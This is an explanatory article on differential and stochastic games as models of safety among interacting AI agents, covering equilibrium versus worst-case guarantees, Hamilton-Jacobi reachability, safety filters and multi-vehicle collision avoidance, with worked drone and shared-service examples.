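# Dynamic game models of safety among interacting AI agents

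## Games that unfold over time, and what "safe" means in them

A dynamic game is a mathematical model of several decision-makers whose actions jointly change a shared state over time. If time is continuous and the state follows a differential equation, the model is a differential game. The theory grew out of military problems, such as how a missile should chase an evading aircraft, and economists later used it to study firms that compete through prices and advertising. In AI safety, it can help analyze whether a system will stay out of dangerous conditions when several AI agents with different goals act on it.

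Most safety research looks at one AI system at a time, usually with one human behind it. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, argue that this leaves out a class of failures, because agents that each serve their own users faithfully can still cause a disaster through their interactions. One of their cases is the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes while trading programs reacted to prices that other trading programs had just moved. Later studies concluded that the programs did not cause the crash but made it worse by exploiting temporary imbalances, so it is a weaker example than its fame suggests. Still, each reaction changed the conditions for the next one, and all of it happened faster than people could step in.

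### The parts of a dynamic game

Suppose two AI agents use the same online service, and the load on that service has a proper level. Write x for the deviation from that level: positive when the load is too high, negative when it is too low. The deviation changes according to

dx/dt = a x + u₁ + u₂

where dx/dt is the rate at which x changes, u₁ and u₂ are the agents' actions (how hard each pushes the load up or down), and a is a fixed number. If a is positive, a deviation feeds on itself, perhaps because users whose requests fail keep sending them again. Take a = 1. If nobody acts, a deviation doubles every 0.69 units of time, and after 3 units it is 20 times as large as at the start.

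Agent i pays

Jᵢ = ∫ (q x² + uᵢ²) dt

which adds up, over the whole course of the game, a charge for the deviation and a charge for the agent's own effort. The number q sets how much the deviation matters relative to effort; take q = 1. Both agents dislike the deviation, and each pays only for its own work, so each would prefer that the other did the correcting. That is the entire conflict in the example. (The example is an illustration, and its figures are plain arithmetic that come from no published study.)

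Every dynamic game has the same components. *Nonzero-Sum Differential Games* (Starr, 1969), a Harvard technical report, gives an early and still readable account of them. It extended control theory from one controller to several with different objectives.

The *players* are the two agents. The *state* is the list of quantities that, together with the players' future actions, determines what happens next. Here the state is the single number x. A real service would need a longer list, since queue length and the number of running servers also affect tomorrow's load. Such quantities are easy to leave out, and leaving them out is a bigger mistake with AI agents. As Hammond and colleagues point out, if the agents keep learning, their strategies also change.

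The *actions* are u₁ and u₂. Each agent chooses its action by a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for each situation the agent can observe. The simplest policy in the example is to push against the deviation in proportion to its size, uᵢ = −kᵢ x, where the number kᵢ is the agent's *gain*. The *dynamics* are the equation that moves the state. If both agents use such policies, the dynamics become dx/dt = (1 − k₁ − k₂) x, so the deviation shrinks to zero whenever the two gains add up to more than 1, however that total is split between the agents.

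*Costs* may include a cost for the final state as well as a running cost. The *horizon* is when the game ends. Starr mostly fixes an end time in advance, while a pursuit game ends when the pursuer catches the evader, which may never happen. For safety, the natural horizon is forever, or at least as long as the system runs.

The last ingredient is *information*, which people tend to underrate. An open-loop player fixes a schedule of actions at the start and follows it whatever happens. A feedback player (Starr's term is "closed loop") sees the current state and reacts to it. With a = 1, an unanticipated error of 0.01 grows a hundredfold in 4.6 units of time if the players are open-loop, while two feedback players whose gains add up to more than 1 shrink it from the moment it appears. Starr analysed these two cases and set aside several others: noisy measurements, measurements of only part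 of the state, and rivals whose costs or way of reasoning are unknown. He thought it hopeless to attempt them before the simple cases were better understood. The cases he set aside are normal for AI agents from different developers, since one company's agent will seldom know exactly what another's is trying to achieve.

### Kinds of game, and kinds of conflict

Some games have no state that changes over time. In a one-shot game, each player chooses once, without seeing the others' choices. For example, each agent decides how many jobs to submit tonight. In a repeated game, the players face the same choice in every round. They can remember earlier rounds and retaliate, but the situation resets each time, as if the service emptied its queue every midnight.

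In a stochastic game (also called a Markov game), the state carries over from one round to the next instead of resetting, so a queue left at night is still there in the morning. The next state is drawn from a probability distribution that depends on the current state and every player's action. A differential game also carries its state forward, but in continuous time and, in its basic form, without chance. With a single player, a stochastic game reduces to a Markov decision process, the standard model behind reinforcement learning, and a differential game reduces to an ordinary optimal control problem.

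Games can also be divided by what the players want. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, as with a missile and its target. In a general-sum game, the players' interests conflict only in part. The shared service is general-sum because a runaway load harms both agents badly. Nearly every other case of practical interest is general-sum too. Hammond and colleagues judge real zero-sum settings to be rare, and expect that agents which serve their users well will both cooperate and compete, much as people do.

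In a general-sum game it is not obvious what should count as a solution. The usual candidate is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no single player gains by changing its own. In symbols, policies s₁\*, …, s_N\* form an equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative policy sᵢ open to it,

Jᵢ(s₁\*, …, sᵢ, …, s_N\*) ≥ Jᵢ(s₁\*, …, sᵢ\*, …, s_N\*).

In the shared-quantity example, the gains k₁ = k₂ = 1 pass this test. If agent 2 uses gain 1, its correction cancels the natural growth of the deviation, so the deviation follows dx/dt = u₁. Starting from x = 1, agent 1's total cost with gain k is (1 + k²)/(2k). This is 1 when k = 1, and 1.25 when k is one half or 2. Agent 1 cannot improve on a gain of 1, and by symmetry neither can agent 2.

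Starr warns against calling such a solution optimal, because the players could usually have done better. If both agents raised their gains to 1.6, each one's loss would fall from 1 at the equilibrium to about 0.81. But neither will do so alone, because the benefit would go mostly to the other. The equilibrium is also secure only against one player changing strategy at a time, so with three or more players, two of them may gain by changing together.

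General-sum games pose a further problem when they have several equilibria. In a zero-sum game, all equilibria give the same result, and each player can follow a different one without harm. In general-sum games, both properties can fail. Starr's example is a couple who would each rather be together than apart but disagree about whether to go to the football game or the fashion show. Going to either one together is an equilibrium, but if she plans for one and he plans for the other, they end up apart.

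### From pursuit problems to general theory

Rufus Isaacs joined the RAND Corporation, a research organisation then working largely for the US Air Force, in 1948. His colleagues were proposing ways for a missile to pursue an aircraft, and every scheme failed against some manoeuvre. Isaacs recalled, in a passage reprinted in MacTutor's *Rufus Philip Isaacs*, that the question of how the missile should pursue had no answer until one also asked how the aircraft should best evade. He issued his first report, *Games of Pursuit*, in November 1951. In one of its games, a driver tries to run down a pedestrian in a large empty parking lot, and the pedestrian's only hope is to hold out until rescue comes.

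Fellow mathematicians told Isaacs that the subject was too hard or not rigorous, and a journal rejected his report. He later considered the rejection understandable, because the report's treatment of continuous games was crude and slightly wrong. According to Breitner's *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games*, Isaacs published the theory only in internal RAND papers until his book came out in 1965.

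Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, defined the discrete-time model now standard in multi-agent reinforcement learning. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call it the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley proved that the two-player zero-sum version has an equilibrium in stationary policies, which depend only on the current state and not on the date or the history. Fink later extended the result to many players with partly conflicting interests, as *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* recounts.

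Research on differential games stayed zero-sum for longer. In 1969, Starr knew of no journal articles on general-sum differential games except two based on his own work. He thought the zero-sum assumption had badly held back applications, even some military ones, because it rules out any interest that the players share. The strongest safety guarantees still come from zero-sum work on pursuit and evasion, while general-sum work describes more realistically what agents want.

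### Safe and cheap are different things

In a dynamic game, "safe" can have an exact meaning. The states that count as a safety violation form the *failure set*, and a course of events is safe if the state never enters that set. If the shared service breaks down when the deviation x reaches 2 in either direction, the failure set is every x with |x| ≥ 2.

The agents' costs do not depend on this limit. Changing it from 2 to 20 therefore leaves the equilibrium and the agents' behaviour the same, even though the danger is very different.

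An unsafe history can have a lower cost than a safe one. Suppose that in one history the agents hold the deviation at 1 for ten units of time, after which it vanishes. To hold it there, each must push with strength one half, so each incurs a cost of 10 × (1 + 0.25) = 12.5. In another history, a sudden surge raises the deviation to 3, and the agents bring it down with gains of 1 each. The deviation is back below 2 after 0.4 units of time, and each agent's total cost is 9, which is lower than in the first history even though the service broke down. Averaging over many runs makes the breakdown even harder to see, since one such surge in a thousand runs adds only 0.009 to the average cost.

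Adding a finite penalty for failure to an agent's cost function does not rule failure out. An agent with a penalty of 1,000 for a breakdown will still accept a one-in-2,000 chance of it to save one unit of effort. An infinite penalty does work, and the literature on pursuit uses something close to it. In *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games* (Bernhard, 2015), the pursuer's cost is infinite if the game never ends, because the pursuer wants capture above everything else. But with an infinite penalty on the failure set, the costs are no longer quadratic, and the problem becomes a different one.

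Isaacs distinguished a *game of degree*, where the outcome is a quantity such as the time until capture or the cost, from a *game of kind*, where the outcome is whether capture happens at all. In a game of kind, Bernhard calls a starting state safe if the evader has a strategy that guarantees escape whatever the pursuer does. Mathematicians have proved that in a very broad range of pursuit games, every starting state is either safe in this sense or one from which the pursuer can force a capture.

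This translates directly to AI agents, with the failure set replacing capture and an agent trying to prevent failure replacing the evader. The *safe set* is then the set of states from which that agent can avoid the failure set forever, whatever the other agents do within stated bounds.

Some tests of AI agents already measure safety this way. Hammond and colleagues cite GovSim, a benchmark in which language models share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution, and the main score is whether the resource survives. Across 15 models, the best survival rate was 54%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figure can't be used to predict how current ones would do. Survival is still the right thing to score, because a high average catch doesn't make up for emptying the lake.

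### Two claims that sound alike

Someone who says that a group of interacting agents is safe may mean either of two things.

- **The worst-case claim:** some policy of mine keeps us out of the failure set whatever you do.
- **The equilibrium claim:** we stay out of the failure set if everyone plays the equilibrium.

The shared service shows how much these differ. Start at x = 1 and let both agents use the equilibrium gain of 1. The deviation shrinks steadily towards zero and never comes near 2, so the equilibrium claim is true. Now suppose that agent 2 stops working because of a crash or an update. Agent 1 keeps correcting with gain 1, which is just enough to cancel the natural growth, so the deviation stays at 1. If agent 2 instead develops a slight fault and pushes the wrong way with a gain of −0.1, the deviation grows and reaches the failure set after about 7 units of time. In both cases,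 agent 1 is still following the policy that was its best reply to a partner doing half the correction.

With a gain of 3, agent 1 could have shrunk the deviation alongside any partner whose gain stays above −2, including one that has stopped or is mildly working against it. This is a small worst-case claim. But if the partner behaves as expected, agent 1's cost is 1.67, compared with 1 under the equilibrium policy. An agent that minimises its own cost and trusts its partner will therefore not choose the gain of 3.

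The equilibrium claim also requires knowledge that the worst-case claim does not. One has to know what every agent wants, and be confident that each optimises well and that they have all settled on the same equilibrium. Starr points out that a player working out its worst-case policy uses only its own cost function, and in effect treats all the others as a single opponent trying to harm it. As a precaution, the player is therefore solving a zero-sum game, even if none of the others is really an enemy.

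The worst-case claim usually can't be established without a bound on what the other agents can do. If agent 1 can push only so hard and agent 2 has no such limit, agent 2 can drive the load anywhere, whatever policy agent 1 follows. Even equal strength is not enough, because agent 2 can cancel every correction while any existing deviation grows on its own. Starr called worst-case play in general excessively pessimistic, since rivals with costs of their own are unlikely to pick the most harmful combination of actions. He also noted that the guaranteed cost is infinite in some quite reasonable games. His objection is a good one when the aim is to do well on average. It has less force when even one breakdown is unacceptable, but it never goes away entirely, because an agent that guards against everything may be too timid to be useful.

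In a zero-sum game the claims coincide, because a player that uses its equilibrium policy has a guaranteed result even if the opponent plays something else. Hammond and colleagues observe that this guarantee lets designers of game-playing systems build a strong player without a model of its opponents. An equilibrium policy gives no such guarantee in general-sum games, even when the agents have the same goal. To show this, they fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5 on different driving rules. One learned to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, as in the United States, and the other to the left, following Indian conventions. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while models without the fine-tuning failed in 2 of 40. The researchers chose the rules so that they would clash, so the failure rate doesn't measure how often agents with incompatible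 habits will meet. But the failures occurred even though the models had the same goal and each rule is safe when everyone follows it.

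## Worst-case guarantees from zero-sum differential games

A worst-case guarantee requires a policy for the agent and the set of starting states from which that policy works. A designer can find both by solving a zero-sum differential game in which the other agent is an adversary whose only aim is to cause a failure. A policy that prevents failure against this adversary also prevents it against anything the real agent could do with the same range of actions. Engineers call this method Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis and have used it mostly for aircraft, drones and cars.

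### Turning failure into a number

Suppose two drones fly in line and an AI agent controls the rear one. Write g for the gap between them in metres, u for how hard the rear drone brakes and w for how hard the front drone brakes. Then

d²g/dt² = u − w

so braking by the rear drone opens the gap and braking by the front drone closes it. The rear drone can brake or accelerate at up to A, and the front drone at up to B. They collide if g falls below zero. The state needs two numbers, the gap and the closing speed c = −dg/dt, because a gap of 4 metres is harmless when the drones are drifting apart and may be hopeless when they are closing fast. (As with the shared service, the figures for this example are plain arithmetic and come from no study.)

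Whether the drones collide is a yes-or-no question, so this is a game of kind in Isaacs's sense. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains the standard way to convert such a game into a game of degree, where the players compete over a quantity. The conversion uses a *margin function* l(x) that is negative inside the failure set and zero or more outside it, usually the distance to the failure set. For the drones, l is the gap g, and for the shared service with its limit of 2, it could be 2 − |x|.

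The next step is to score a whole course of events by its worst moment:

J = the smallest value of l(x(s)) over all times s.

The agent tries to maximize J and the adversary tries to minimize it. Because J is a minimum, nothing that happens later can raise it, so a brief breakdown always shows in J, whereas it can be obscured in the summed costs of the shared service.

The *safety value function* V(x) is the score that results from state x when both sides play optimally, which is the margin the agent can guarantee. The safe set is the set of states with V(x) ≥ 0. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless et al., 2026) lists avoidance as one of five standard tasks this approach can handle. The others, such as reaching a target in time, use the same method with a different score.

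V is more useful than l because trouble usually starts before any rule is broken. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the basic problem of safety-critical control is that an action can look harmless now and still lead to a state from which nobody can prevent a disaster. In such a state, l is still positive but V is already negative. For example, if the drones are 3 metres apart and closing fast, they have not collided but may no longer be able to avoid it.

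### The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation

To find V, we first consider a game of finite length τ, where V(x, τ) is the margin the agent can guarantee over that time. The state changes at the rate dx/dt = f(x, u, w). When no time remains, only the current margin counts, so V(x, 0) = l(x).

Now let a very short time h pass. The worst moment of the whole game is either the present moment or some moment in the rest of the game. Therefore, up to an error that vanishes as h shrinks,

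V(x, τ) = min{ l(x), max over u of min over w of V(x + h f(x, u, w), τ − h) }.

This is the principle of dynamic programming. The players choose only their actions for the next instant, and V already gives the value of best play after that.

For small h, the value a moment later is approximately

V(x, τ) + h [ ∇V · f(x, u, w) − ∂V/∂τ ].

Here ∇V is the gradient, which lists how much V changes per unit change in each part of the state. If V is smaller than l(x), the worst moment lies ahead. The second term in the minimum then has to equal V(x, τ), so the bracket must come to zero once both players have chosen. If V equals l(x), the present moment is the worst one, and the bracket only has to be zero or more. A single line covers both cases:

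min{ l(x) − V, −∂V/∂τ + H(x, ∇V) } = 0,

where H(x, p) = max over u of min over w of p · f(x, u, w).

The product ∇V · f is the rate at which the current motion raises the guaranteed margin. H, the *Hamiltonian*, is the highest such rate the agent can secure at this instant against the most harmful reply. The term ∂V/∂τ is the change in the guaranteed margin when the game lasts slightly longer, which is never positive because a longer game only gives the adversary more chances. The part with H and ∂V/∂τ, set equal to zero, is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. The other part, l(x) − V, caps V at the present margin. Without the cap, V would depend only on the final state, and a drone could pass straight through the other one and still count as safe.

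Safety without an end date requires letting τ grow. In many systems V converges as τ grows because, as Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, once a controller has had enough time to steer out of danger, more time rarely changes the outcome. The time derivative then drops out, leaving min{ l(x) − V, H(x, ∇V) } = 0. V often has kinks where its gradient does not exist, so mathematicians use a special notion of solution, the viscosity solution, to identify the right function. The limit can also jump between neighboring states, which some researchers prevent by discounting the distant future.

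### Who sees what

In the Hamiltonian, the agent chooses u first and the adversary then chooses w knowing u. In the full game, the adversary follows a rule that can use everything the agent has done up to the current instant, but nothing it will do later. Bansal and colleagues call this an instantaneous informational advantage, and they point out that the adversary need not actually observe the agent. A gust of wind doesn't respond to a pilot's controls, but a guarantee has to cover every possible gust, including the one that is worst for whatever the pilot just did.

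The value under this arrangement is the *lower value*. If the agent instead chooses second at each instant, the value is the *upper value*, which is never smaller. The difference can be large. Suppose dx/dt = uw, where one player chooses u and the other chooses w, each either −1 or 1, and the system fails when x falls below zero. If the adversary chooses second, it always picks the opposite sign, so x falls at rate 1 and a system starting at x = 5 fails just after 5 units of time. If the agent chooses second, it always matches the adversary's sign, so x rises and the system never fails.

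The two values agree when the order of choice makes no difference to the Hamiltonian, that is, when

max over u of min over w of p · f(x, u, w) = min over w of max over u of p · f(x, u, w)

for every state x and every vector p. This is *Isaacs's condition*. It holds whenever the two players' effects on the motion simply add up, as they do for the drones, because the best u is then the same whatever w is. It also holds in the uw game if both players may choose any number between −1 and 1. Each can then choose 0, and x stays put in either order. When the condition fails, the lower value is the one to use for safety, since it doesn't depend on the agent being quicker than its opponent.

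### The gap, worked by hand

For the drones, dg/dt = −c and dc/dt = w − u. A higher closing speed never helps the agent, so V never increases as c rises. In the Hamiltonian, the agent therefore brakes at full strength A and the adversary at full strength B.

If A is larger than B, the closing speed falls at rate A − B and reaches zero after c/(A − B) seconds. The average closing speed during that time is c/2, so the gap shrinks by c²/(2(A − B)). Hence

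V = g − c²/(2(A − B)) while the drones are closing, and V = g otherwise.

This function satisfies the equation. While the drones are closing, each metre of gap adds one to V, so the gap shrinking at rate c lowers V at rate c. The closing speed c also falls by A − B per second, and each unit it loses raises V by c/(A − B), which raises V at rate c. The two effects cancel, so the Hamiltonian is zero.

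So the rear drone is safe if the gap is at least c²/(2(A − B)). With c = 4 and A = 3, the gap must be 4 metres if B = 1, 8 metres if B = 2, and 80 metres if B = 2.9. At B = 3, the agent can no longer reduce the closing speed if the front drone brakes fully, so no gap is large enough once the drones are closing. If B exceeds 3, no state is safe, because the front drone can eventually close any gap, even if the closing speed starts at zero. The agent can still guarantee safety for a limited time. With B = 4 and c = 4, a gap of 10 metres is enough for two seconds.

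The agent can't determine B from its initial measurements, so the value comes from a data sheet or someone's judgement, and the guarantee depends on it. Suppose the designers assume B = 1 and the rear drone is closing at 4 metres per second with a gap of exactly 4 metres, which their calculation correctly marks as safe for that value of B. If the front drone brakes at 2 instead, the drones collide after 1.2 seconds at 2.8 metres per second, even though the rear drone braked as hard as it could from the start.

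### The safety filter

An agent that always followed the safety policy would be of little use. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) points out that controllers taken directly from the solution never let the guaranteed margin fall. The rear drone could never move closer to the drone ahead, even from a kilometre away. Engineers therefore use the solution as a *safety filter*, which lets an ordinary task policy control the agent and overrides it only when necessary.

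Wang and colleagues describe a filter as three parts: a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, a monitor that checks the action the task policy proposes, and a rule for intervening. The value function provides the first two. The fallback takes the action that maximises the Hamiltonian, and the monitor checks the sign of V. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) gives the rule for discrete-time systems. The filter allows the proposed action if the next state would still have a non-negative value under the worst disturbance, and otherwise substitutes the fallback. Checking the next state rather than the present one matters because a drone that closes at 4 metres per second and checks ten times a second covers 40 centimetres between checks.

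The main attraction of filters for AI systems is that the guarantee doesn't depend on the task policy, which can be anything, including a neural network that nobody understands. The policy's quality does affect how well the agent does its job and how often the filter has to step in.

But overriding at the last moment has a drawback. Suppose the designers assume B = 1, while the front drone flies steadily and the agent wants to keep closing at 4 metres per second. The filter does nothing until the gap is 4 metres, then brakes at full strength. Since the front drone isn't braking, V rises at once and the filter returns control to the agent. The agent resumes its approach, V falls back to zero, and the filter brakes at full strength again. Wang and colleagues warn of this chatter.

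A smoother kind of filter limits how fast the margin may shrink. It requires dV/dt ≥ −αV for a chosen positive number α, and picks the permitted action closest to the one the agent proposed. A function that makes this always possible is a *control barrier function*. With α = 1 and a closing speed of 4, the rear drone has to brake with at least 3 − V/2. It starts braking gently at a gap of 10 metres. If it were still closing at 4, it would need half strength at 7 metres and full strength only at 4 metres. However, barrier functions are hard to find, and those that designers find often protect a smaller set of states than the largest possible safe set.

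*Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) compared smooth and last-moment filters with 83 people in a realistic car-racing simulator, where the filter corrected the driver's steering and braking. Compared with no assistance, the smooth filter improved safety and satisfaction without making drivers feel less in control. Compared with the last-moment filter, it made drivers feel more in control and more comfortable, and it was at least as robust. The team had learned the value function with a neural network from experience in the simulator, so the results show that a filter can work well without a formal guarantee, but not that the guarantee still holds when the value function is learned.

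### Solving the equation in 2026

Most of the theory is decades old, but one step needed correcting. Researchers use *level-set theorems*, which relate the sign of the value function V to which player wins, to identify the safe set from V. In *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026) found that several published versions of these theorems are wrong for states where V is exactly zero.

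Their corrected theorem, for games of fixed length, has two conditions that earlier work often left out. The failure set must include its own boundary. And for each state and each action of the agent, the velocities that the adversary can produce must form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two possible velocities is also possible. Under these conditions the agent can stay safe exactly when V is greater than zero. (The rule V ≥ 0 belongs to the other convention, in which the boundary counts as safe. In the drone example, it treats two drones that just touch at zero speed as not having collided.)

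One of their counterexamples shows why convexity matters. An object moves at constant speed towards a single-point obstacle straight ahead. The agent can push it sideways with any strength from −1 to 1, but the adversary can push only at −1 or 1. The value is zero, so the theorem in a standard 2005 paper by Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin classes the start as unsafe. Yet the agent can always escape. It waits without pushing, and because the adversary cannot push with zero strength, the object must at some moment be off to one side. The agent then pushes that way at full strength from then on. The adversary can at best cancel this push, so the object stays off to the side and misses the obstacle.

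In this case the old theorem is too cautious. The second counterexample, about reaching a goal, is more worrying because a published theorem guarantees success that the adversary can prevent. Hirsch and colleagues say that practitioners need not worry about this immediately. That seems right, since a designer who keeps a small buffer inside the computed boundary avoids the disputed states, and numerical error makes the boundary imprecise anyway.

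The larger obstacle has been computing time. The standard method divides the range of each state variable into grid points and solves the equation at every combination, so each extra variable multiplies the work. Computing a safe set typically took minutes to hours, so engineers did it in advance and the agent looked up the answer while running. If the wind or the opponent's strength changed in the meantime, the stored answer was out of date.

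*Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) reports a solver fast enough to redo the calculation while the robot moves. On a single workstation graphics card, it solves a standard pursuit problem with three state variables 112 times a second, using 51 grid points per variable. With four variables, it reaches 61 solutions a second, but only on a coarse grid of 31 points per variable. At 51 points, each four-variable solution takes 0.22 seconds, too slow for most control loops. A six-variable problem would need 17.6 billion grid cells at that resolution. Weekly and Bayen acknowledge that the problem still grows exponentially with the number of variables, and that other methods remain the right choice above four.

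The accuracy checks in the same paper show that a computed guarantee depends on numerical choices. On the four-variable problem with default settings, the new solver's unsafe set was about 7% smaller than the reference solver's. Two defensible numerical choices explained nearly all of the difference, and the solvers agreed to within 0.6% once those choices were matched. But a smaller unsafe set makes the filter less cautious, and the default output would not have alerted a user to this. Weekly and Bayen also advise treating a thin band along the boundary as uncertain. They have not yet tested the solver as a safety filter on a robot whose surroundings change during a mission, which they call the most direct test of their claim.

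For larger systems, researchers train neural networks to approximate V. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* describes one approach, in which a learned controller plays repeatedly against a learned adversary. The training keeps a collection of past adversaries so that the controller doesn't adapt to just one. This approach handles systems far too large to solve on a grid, but the result covers only the worst adversary found during training, which may not be the worst possible.

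A network can also take the assumptions as inputs. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, trained such a network for a vehicle model with eight state variables. Its inputs include the road's friction, the shape of the track boundary and the strength of the adversary. In the drone example, B would be an adjustable input. They ran the filter on a full-size car near the limit of its grip, and lap times across three versions differed by only 3.1%. This small difference is encouraging because it suggests that the protection slows the car very little, but lap times don't measure how strong an opponent the car could withstand.

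### Is the worst case too cautious?

The drone example shows the pessimism that Starr objected to. A rear drone that guards against the front drone braking at 2 has to keep twice the distance all year, even if the front drone brakes at 2 only once in that year.

Sometimes no safety guarantee is possible in the worst case. Bahati, Gibson and Bayen (2021), in *Multi-Adversarial Safety Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles*, studied a self-driving car that follows another car. A safe set exists when only the driver in front is hostile, but not when there is a second hostile driver behind, even though the self-driving car can brake and accelerate harder than either of them. The middle car's acceleration cancels out of the equation for the total space between the other two, so if the front car brakes while the rear car speeds up, that space disappears whatever the middle car does.

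The usual reply is to restrict the adversary to plausible behaviour. Bahati and colleagues replaced the hostile driver behind with a standard model of how people follow a car and let the adversary choose only the driver's reaction time, after which a safe set existed again. This result comes from a short simulation study of work in progress, and they acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover some real drivers, because they will not fit the model.

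A more flexible version lets the agent learn what kind of opponent it faces. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) simulates a car that meets a person crossing the road, who may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider. In the model, a pedestrian moves at up to 2 metres per second in either direction, and a rider at up to 8 metres per second in one direction. The car updates its belief about which type it faces, and when its belief in one type drops below 0.2, the filter stops guarding against that type's actions. The belief is part of the state, so the calculation accounts for how the opponent's movements will change it.

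The filter becomes less restrictive, but the guarantee becomes weaker in two ways. First, it is now probabilistic, because with 18 state variables only a learned approximation is practical, and that has to be checked by sampling. The basic check simulates many runs from random starting states and counts the failures. If 688 runs all end safely, the failure rate is at most 1% with 99.9% confidence (the figures follow from the formula in Hu's paper). Hu's method concentrates the check on situations where the car's beliefs are likely to be reliable, and so certifies a larger safe set. Second, the 1% limit applies only to starting states and opponents like those in the simulation, so an opponent that deliberately looks for failures could cause them more often.

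The guarantee also comes to depend on the agent's beliefs, which an opponent can manipulate. In Hu's simulation, the adversary learned to move so that the car's belief stayed close to even between the two types. This mostly keeps the car cautious, since it continues to guard against both. It is more dangerous if the opponent makes the agent confident in the wrong type. Suppose the front drone is either a gentle type with B = 1 or a rough type with B = 2, and the rear drone starts out undecided. If the rear drone sees behaviour slightly more than four times as likely from the gentle type as from the rough type, its belief in the rough type falls below 0.2. The distance it keeps at a closing speed of 4 then drops from 8 metres to 4. If the front drone is in fact a rough type that was flying gently, it can now cause the collision calculated above by braking hard.

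How tightly to restrict the adversary therefore depends on the basis for the restriction. The bound can safely include a hardware limit, such as a motor's maximum thrust, because the other agent cannot exceed it whatever its intent. A record of gentle behaviour is a much weaker basis, because an agent that intends harm can build the same record.

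## Worst-case guarantees with many agents or with language models

The two drones had a state of two numbers, simple equations of motion and one opponent each. AI agents often meet in larger groups, and much of their communication is text. With more agents, the computation soon becomes too large, and the shortcut of checking the agents two at a time fails. With language models, it isn't even clear what to use as the state.

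### How the computation grows

Solving the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation on a grid with 100 points per state variable takes a million points for three variables and a trillion for six.

A vehicle that moves in a plane at constant speed has a position (two numbers) and a heading. Whether two such vehicles collide depends only on three numbers, their relative position and heading. Each further vehicle adds three more. In 2016, a laptop took about a minute to solve a two-vehicle problem. A third vehicle would multiply the number of grid points by a million, so the computation would take almost two years and the answer would fill 4 terabytes at four bytes per point. A computer a million times faster could handle only one more vehicle in the same time.

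### Why guarantees for pairs do not add up

A designer could solve the two-vehicle problem once, store the solution in a table and apply it to every pair, but this does not guarantee that the whole group is safe. Eight identical vehicles form 28 pairs, so each check would take 28 look-ups. Every collision involves two vehicles, so the group is safe as long as every pair stays apart. However, the table only shows that each pair *can* stay apart, and the manoeuvre that avoids one vehicle may cause a collision with another.

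Suppose three drones fly in a line they cannot leave. The front drone flies steadily at 8 metres per second and the rear one at 10, with 20 metres between them. The middle drone flies halfway between them at 9. It can avoid the front drone by slowing to 8 or the rear drone by speeding up to 10, but the space between the outer drones shrinks by 2 metres every second whatever it does, so a collision follows within 10 seconds. The self-driving car caught between two hostile drivers faced the same problem, although none of these drones is hostile.

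In a region of states that engineers call a *leaky corner*, each pair of agents is inside its own safe set, yet the group cannot satisfy all the constraints together. According to *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025), nobody knows a general way to find leaky corners without redoing the analysis with all the constraints included, which is the computation the pairwise shortcut was meant to avoid.

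### Three vehicles, and then four

*Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Mixed Integer Programming* (Chen, Shih and Tomlin, 2016) shows how to guarantee safety for three vehicles using only the two-vehicle solution. That solution gives a vehicle a manoeuvre that avoids one other vehicle whatever the other does, so only one vehicle in each pair has to avoid the other. The other is then free to avoid the third vehicle.

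A small optimization program assigns these duties at each moment. Write d_ij = 1 if vehicle i has to avoid vehicle j, and 0 otherwise. The program maximizes the sum of c_ij d_ij under two rules:

d_ij + d_ji ≤ 1 for every pair, and Σⱼ d_ij ≤ 1 for every vehicle i.

Under these rules, no two vehicles avoid each other, and no vehicle has to avoid more than one other. The rewards c_ij set a fixed order of priority. When all three vehicles are in conflict, the program gains 36 if vehicle 1 avoids 2, 25 if 2 avoids 3 and 16 if 3 avoids 1. The rewards for the reverse assignments are 4, 1 and 9. The best assignment is therefore for 1 to avoid 2, 2 to avoid 3 and 3 to avoid 1, a cycle that covers every pair exactly once.

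Chen and colleagues proved that three vehicles will stay safe if they start in a state where each can carry out its duty in this cycle. In 200 simulations of three vehicles with these assigned duties, there were no violations. They also simulated vehicles that each avoided whichever neighbour was currently most dangerous. Vehicles 1 and 3 avoided each other, which let 2 and 3 come closer, and then 2 and 3 avoided each other, which let 1 and 3 come closer. This continued until the vehicles were in each other's danger zones.

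The argument stops at three vehicles because larger groups have more pairs than duties. Three vehicles form three pairs and can take on three duties, but four vehicles form six pairs and can take on only four duties, and eight vehicles form 28 pairs with only eight duties. Chen and colleagues claim no hard guarantee beyond three vehicles, although their method still did much better than the comparison in simulations with up to eight.

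Even with three vehicles, the guarantee is weaker than the one for two, because it holds only if all three follow the assignment. If vehicle 2 doesn't avoid vehicle 3 as assigned, vehicle 1 still avoids vehicle 2, but vehicles 2 and 3 could collide. Vehicle 3 may be unable to take over, because by then only vehicle 2 may be able to guarantee that they stay apart. AI agents from different developers would need a shared protocol, and the guarantee would hold only if they all followed it.

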